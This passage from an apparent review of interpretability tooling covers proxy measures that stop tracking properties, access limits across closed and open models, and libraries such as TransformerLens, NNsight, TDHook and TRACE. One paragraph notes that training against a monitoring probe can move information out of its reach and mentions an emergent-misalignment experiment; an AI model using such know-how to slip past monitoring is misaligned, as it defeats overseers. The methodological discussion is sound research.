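A measurement can also stop tracking a property when nobody optimizes the measurement directly. Researchers have often measured in-context learning by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. In Şahin and colleagues' altered models, this measure got worse during training even as accuracy on the non-copying tasks improved, because it had mostly been tracking copying. When the researchers computed it only on tokens that copying could not predict, the ordinary model and the main altered model were statistically indistinguishable.

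Choosing between runs is a milder form of optimization. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best reading. If real quality and noise are both normally distributed and each accounts for half the variance in the readings, the best reading will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, but only half of that lead will be real. The developer needs a second measurement to find out how good the chosen model is.

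For this reason, developers should keep a measurement used for monitoring out of the loss and, as far as possible, out of decisions about the run. If a developer trains against one probe, a new probe fitted to different examples can show whether the information has moved. But two linear probes may miss the same information, so tests of the model's behaviour are a better check. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes an experiment that keeps training and evaluation separate. An extra training objective would preserve the original model's questionnaire answers under a range of personas, and the evaluation would use personas and questions left out of that objective.

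## Model support and user effort

Most researchers study models that somebody else trained, so what they can measure depends first on what the developer released and then on the software they use.

### What each kind of model allows

Probes, PCA and intrinsic-dimension estimates use hidden states, so they require either the model's weights or a service that runs the model and returns them. Finding when a change happened during training requires a series of checkpoints, and measuring during training requires control of the training code.

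| | Final weights | Checkpoints from the original training | Control of the training code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, such as GPT-4 | Developer only | Developer only | Developer only |
| Open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1 | Yes | Usually not | Only for further training |
| Fully open model, such as Pythia | Yes | Yes, at the steps the developer chose | Only for further training and reruns |
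| One's own run | Yes | Yes, if saved | Yes |

Outsiders can't use any of these approaches on a closed model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out that commercial interfaces don't give access to intermediate activations or gradients. The developer's own staff can still examine these internals. Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon for inspecting large models, and the OpenAI researchers who studied persona features worked on GPT-4o.

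Anyone with the final weights of an open-weight model can probe its hidden states, describe their geometry and edit them. Someone who fine-tunes the model can also take measurements during that training. But these measurements would show how fine-tuning changes a property, not how the property first developed.

Fully open models come with checkpoints, training data and code. A researcher can restart Pythia from a checkpoint with hooks attached, but the readings come from the new run, which may not match the original exactly.

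The comparison table in the TRACE paper lists the toolkit's model support as "Any custom PyTorch model". This means the code can read any such model, but a user can measure a training run only by attaching TRACE while the model trains. Llama 3.1 runs in PyTorch, for example, but its pretraining is already over. Someone who has only the finished model can use TRACE only for post-hoc analysis.

The table's entry for post-hoc probing, "Any checkpoint", is arguably broader. A probe needs only an array of hidden states, so it works equally well on a model written in JAX, another software library. Aljaafari and colleagues write that TRACE builds standard transformers by default and that custom models typically need minor adjustments. They list integration with Hugging Face as a planned extension.

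Even when the weights are public, a model can be too large to run. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB, which requires at least eleven 80 GB GPUs. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps a selection of open-weight models loaded on shared servers and runs users' experiments there. Users need an access key and permission from the model's provider. In the developers' tests, experiments on models with 3 billion weights or more ran faster on NDIF than on a dedicated machine. NDIF would help with studying a series of checkpoints only if it hosted each one.

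The same researchers surveyed the models used in 184 interpretability papers. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. The researchers suggest that engineering barriers are part of the reason. But small models are also cheaper, and Pythia is a good choice for studying training because it has a complete series of checkpoints, even though stronger models exist. The survey therefore doesn't show how many researchers wanted to use a larger model and couldn't.

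### How libraries reach the hidden states

Developers name the parts of their models differently. The documentation for nnterp, an interpretability library by Clément Dumas, notes that GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h`, while Llama's are under `model.layers`. A script written for one name fails on the other model. Interpretability libraries handle this by reimplementing the model, wrapping the original code in an adapter, or attaching generic hooks and having the user supply the names.

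TransformerLens used to reimplement models in its own transformer code and convert the original weights to fit. This let the same analysis script work on every supported model. But supporting each new architecture took a lot of programming, and any difference from the original code could introduce a bug. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, TransformerLens took more than three times as long as their own library to load Llama 3.1 8B, probably because of the conversion. Once the model was loaded, an intervention ran at about the same speed in both libraries.

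*TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a different design in April 2026. The library now keeps Hugging Face's code and wraps it in an adapter. The adapter maps the model's parts onto standard components, such as attention and normalization, and attaches hooks with uniform names. Models with the same architecture share one adapter. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families, whereas version 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

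The TRACE table, from July 2025, describes TransformerLens as supporting "HuggingFace models only (limited)". The "limited" label is now out of date, but "HuggingFace models only" still largely holds because the new loader expects a Hugging Face model. The goal in a Manifund funding proposal was to let users load any PyTorch model by configuring one file, but Larson's announcement describes adapters only for Hugging Face models.

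Larson also lists unfinished work. The new loader lacks the old options for spreading a model over several GPUs. Loading quantized models, whose weights are stored in fewer bits to save memory, still needs testing and documentation. Support is at the proof-of-concept stage for state-space models, which process sequences without standard attention, and for hybrids that combine them with transformers. According to the TransformerLens project page, the main verification suite doesn't yet cover state-space models such as Mamba, which have separate tests.

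The developers may not have tested all 9,000 models. According to TransformerLens's *TransformerBridge Models* page, they are still verifying models and check the quality of generated text only in English.

Researchers who upgrade TransformerLens may also get different numbers from the same script. The old loader changed the weights by default, for example by centring those that write to the hidden state, which changes the hidden states but not the model's next-token probabilities. A hidden state of (3, 1, 2) would become (1, −1, 0), shortening it from 3.7 to 1.4, so a filter that removes unusually long vectors might remove different tokens. The new loader leaves the weights unchanged, according to the TransformerLens migration guide, and users have to turn on a compatibility mode to get the old behaviour.

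NNsight, a library by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, can wrap any PyTorch model. The user writes ordinary Python inside a block of code, and the library runs each instruction when the model reaches the relevant layer. In an example from the documentation, a few lines set the output of GPT-2's first layer to zero and save the hidden states from a later layer. The saved states contain 768 numbers for each of the prompt's ten tokens.

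The 2024 paper describes how NNsight turns such a block into a graph of operations, which it can run locally or send to NDIF. The server returns only the values the user asked to save, so if the user's code computes a summary on the server, the user doesn't have to download the full hidden states.

A generic library still requires the user to know the model's structure. In GPT-2, for instance, a layer returns a plain array but its attention component returns several values, so the user's script has to select the right one. The nnterp library adds standard names on top of NNsight without replacing the original model code. *nnterp* (2025) argues that researchers therefore don't have to choose between a uniform interface and a faithful copy of the model.

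TDHook also works with any PyTorch model, including systems made of several networks. In *TDHook*, Poupart (2025) demonstrates it on a chess model that outputs a move and the chances of a win, draw or loss. He also probes an agent trained to balance a double pendulum, which has one network that chooses actions and another that estimates how well the agent is doing.

Linear probes predicted the agent's action better from the first network than from the second. Probes on both networks outperformed a baseline that used only the agent's raw observations, except in the last layers of the second network, where the probe overfitted. Ready-made code made the experiment easier to run, but Poupart still needed the baseline and separate test data to interpret the scores.

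TDHook comes with more than 25 methods. Its *Methods* page lists example notebooks for linear probing and for estimating intrinsic dimension with TwoNN and local PCA. NNsight gives access to internal values but leaves the analysis to the user. Support for training loops that run on several GPUs or machines is still on TDHook's list of future work.

### Where the effort goes

The effort ratings in the TRACE table ("Low" for TRACE and "High" for the alternatives) mainly reflect coding effort, which is only part of the work.

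| Work | Probing saved weights | PCA of saved weights | Intrinsic dimension from saved weights | TRACE during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Script or ready-made notebook | Short script | Script or ready-made notebook | Configuration file, plus model, tokenizer and data |
| Labelling data | Needed | None | None | Needed for probes and for checking predictions by category |
| Training probes | One per property and layer, plus controls | None | None | Needed, with the files supplied by the user |
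| Choosing settings | Layer, token, type of probe, data split | Layer, tokens, centring, summary | Layer, tokens, estimator, scale, number of points | Settings for every measure, plus the interval |
| Computing | One pass per checkpoint, then a small classifier | One pass per checkpoint, then usually seconds | One pass per checkpoint, then often minutes | Repeated measurements that can slow training |
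| Interpreting results | Is the property only decodable, or does the model use it? | What do the components mean, and do they matter? | What does the estimate track? | The same questions, plus whether changes that coincide are related |

TRACE saves users the most work on coding. With a few settings, a user can have it measure intrinsic dimensions every 500 steps. The package plots the results and saves them in standard formats. Dimension estimates and curvature need neither labels nor probe files, so "Low" plausibly describes the setup for those measures.

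The case for TRACE is less convincing for someone who already has training code. In the sample code, the user passes the model and data to TRACE's own `Trainer`, which runs the training loop. A developer with a custom loop that runs on many GPUs would have to integrate it with `Trainer`, and Aljaafari and colleagues demonstrate TRACE only on a single GPU.

Writing a custom script is probably also less work than it was in 2025. The nnsight documentation now includes instructions for coding agents, and Larson is developing a tool in which Claude drafts the adapter for a new architecture. If this kind of help works well, labelling, checking and interpretation will make up a larger share of the effort.

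A poor choice of settings also causes more work with live measurement, because correcting it means repeating the run unless someone saved checkpoints.

### Labels, probe files and ABSynth

To measure parts of speech or semantic roles with TRACE's probes, the user needs text with those labels. A single call to ABSynth, the companion program, generates 10,000 sentences with a part-of-speech tag for each word and roles such as agent and location.

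ABSynth also lets the user set the size of each word class, the mix of sentence types and the share of simple, medium and complex sentences. It draws words with very unequal frequencies, as in natural language, where a few words account for much of any text.

The worked example in the TRACE paper has 25,000 sentences averaging 4.17 tokens each, or about 104,000 tokens. ABSynth avoids all of the work of labeling them by hand, which would take about 145 hours at five seconds per token.

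But the labels apply only to the generated sentences, which use invented words such as *noun139*. They suit a small model trained on the same artificial language. Someone training a model on web text needs labelled web text, which ABSynth can't supply. Aljaafari and colleagues plan to add automatic annotation with tools such as NLTK, a Python library for processing language.

An automatic tagger can supply part-of-speech labels, but it makes mistakes. If 3% of its tags were wrong, a probe that recovered every true tag would score only 97% when graded against the tagger's labels. The user also has to align the labels with the model's tokens. When a tokenizer splits *walked* into *walk* and *ed*, the user has to decide which hidden state gets the verb tag.

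Labelling some properties takes more than a tagger. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, needed a second language model to mark answers as right or wrong. A generator of artificial sentences could not have produced those labels.

The user also has to train the probes beforehand, because TRACE loads them from files. This training requires hidden states from a model similar to the one about to be trained.

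A user could train the probes on an earlier run and load them into the next one. But if the two runs start from different random weights, they may store the same information in very different directions, as the MultiBERTs runs did. A probe could then score low in the new run even if the information is there, because the probe was fitted to the earlier run's direction.

Refitting avoids that problem but adds work. With 140 readings, two layers and two sets of labels, it would take 560 probes. A script can train them, but the user still has to provide held-out examples and check the results.

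Users also have to check that the model and corpus settings are compatible. In the TRACE paper's example, the model has a vocabulary of 7,000 tokens, but the corpus summary lists 7,910. Anyone who copied both settings would need to find out how the software handles the other 910 or enlarge the model's vocabulary.

### Evidence for the effort ratings

No user study or timing of people at work supports the effort ratings in the TRACE table. The papers on NNsight and TDHook don't provide this evidence, because they mostly compare software performance.

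In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed value makes the model continue "The truth is the" with a word like *lie* instead of *truth*. The core of this edit takes six lines of code with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight. This suggests that NNsight is more convenient for small edits, but it is weak evidence of how long a whole study would take. A newcomer might also spend longer learning the library than writing the extra lines.

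Poupart's benchmark is broader. He took the introductory task from each rival library's documentation, reproduced it in TDHook, and compared running time and memory in more than a hundred variations. He also found that TDHook needs about half as much disk space as TransformerLens. These figures don't measure human effort. He says he chose the features in his comparison table to highlight his library's strengths, but he recommends other libraries for some purposes, including TransformerLens for its specialized language model tools.

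A direct test would give people with similar experience the same model and task, such as finding when a grammatical property becomes decodable. Some would use TRACE and others a script that reads checkpoints. The researchers would record the time to a correct answer, including labelling and probe training, and count how many people reached a wrong conclusion. The DEFault++ study had 21 participants, which shows that a small team can run such a test.
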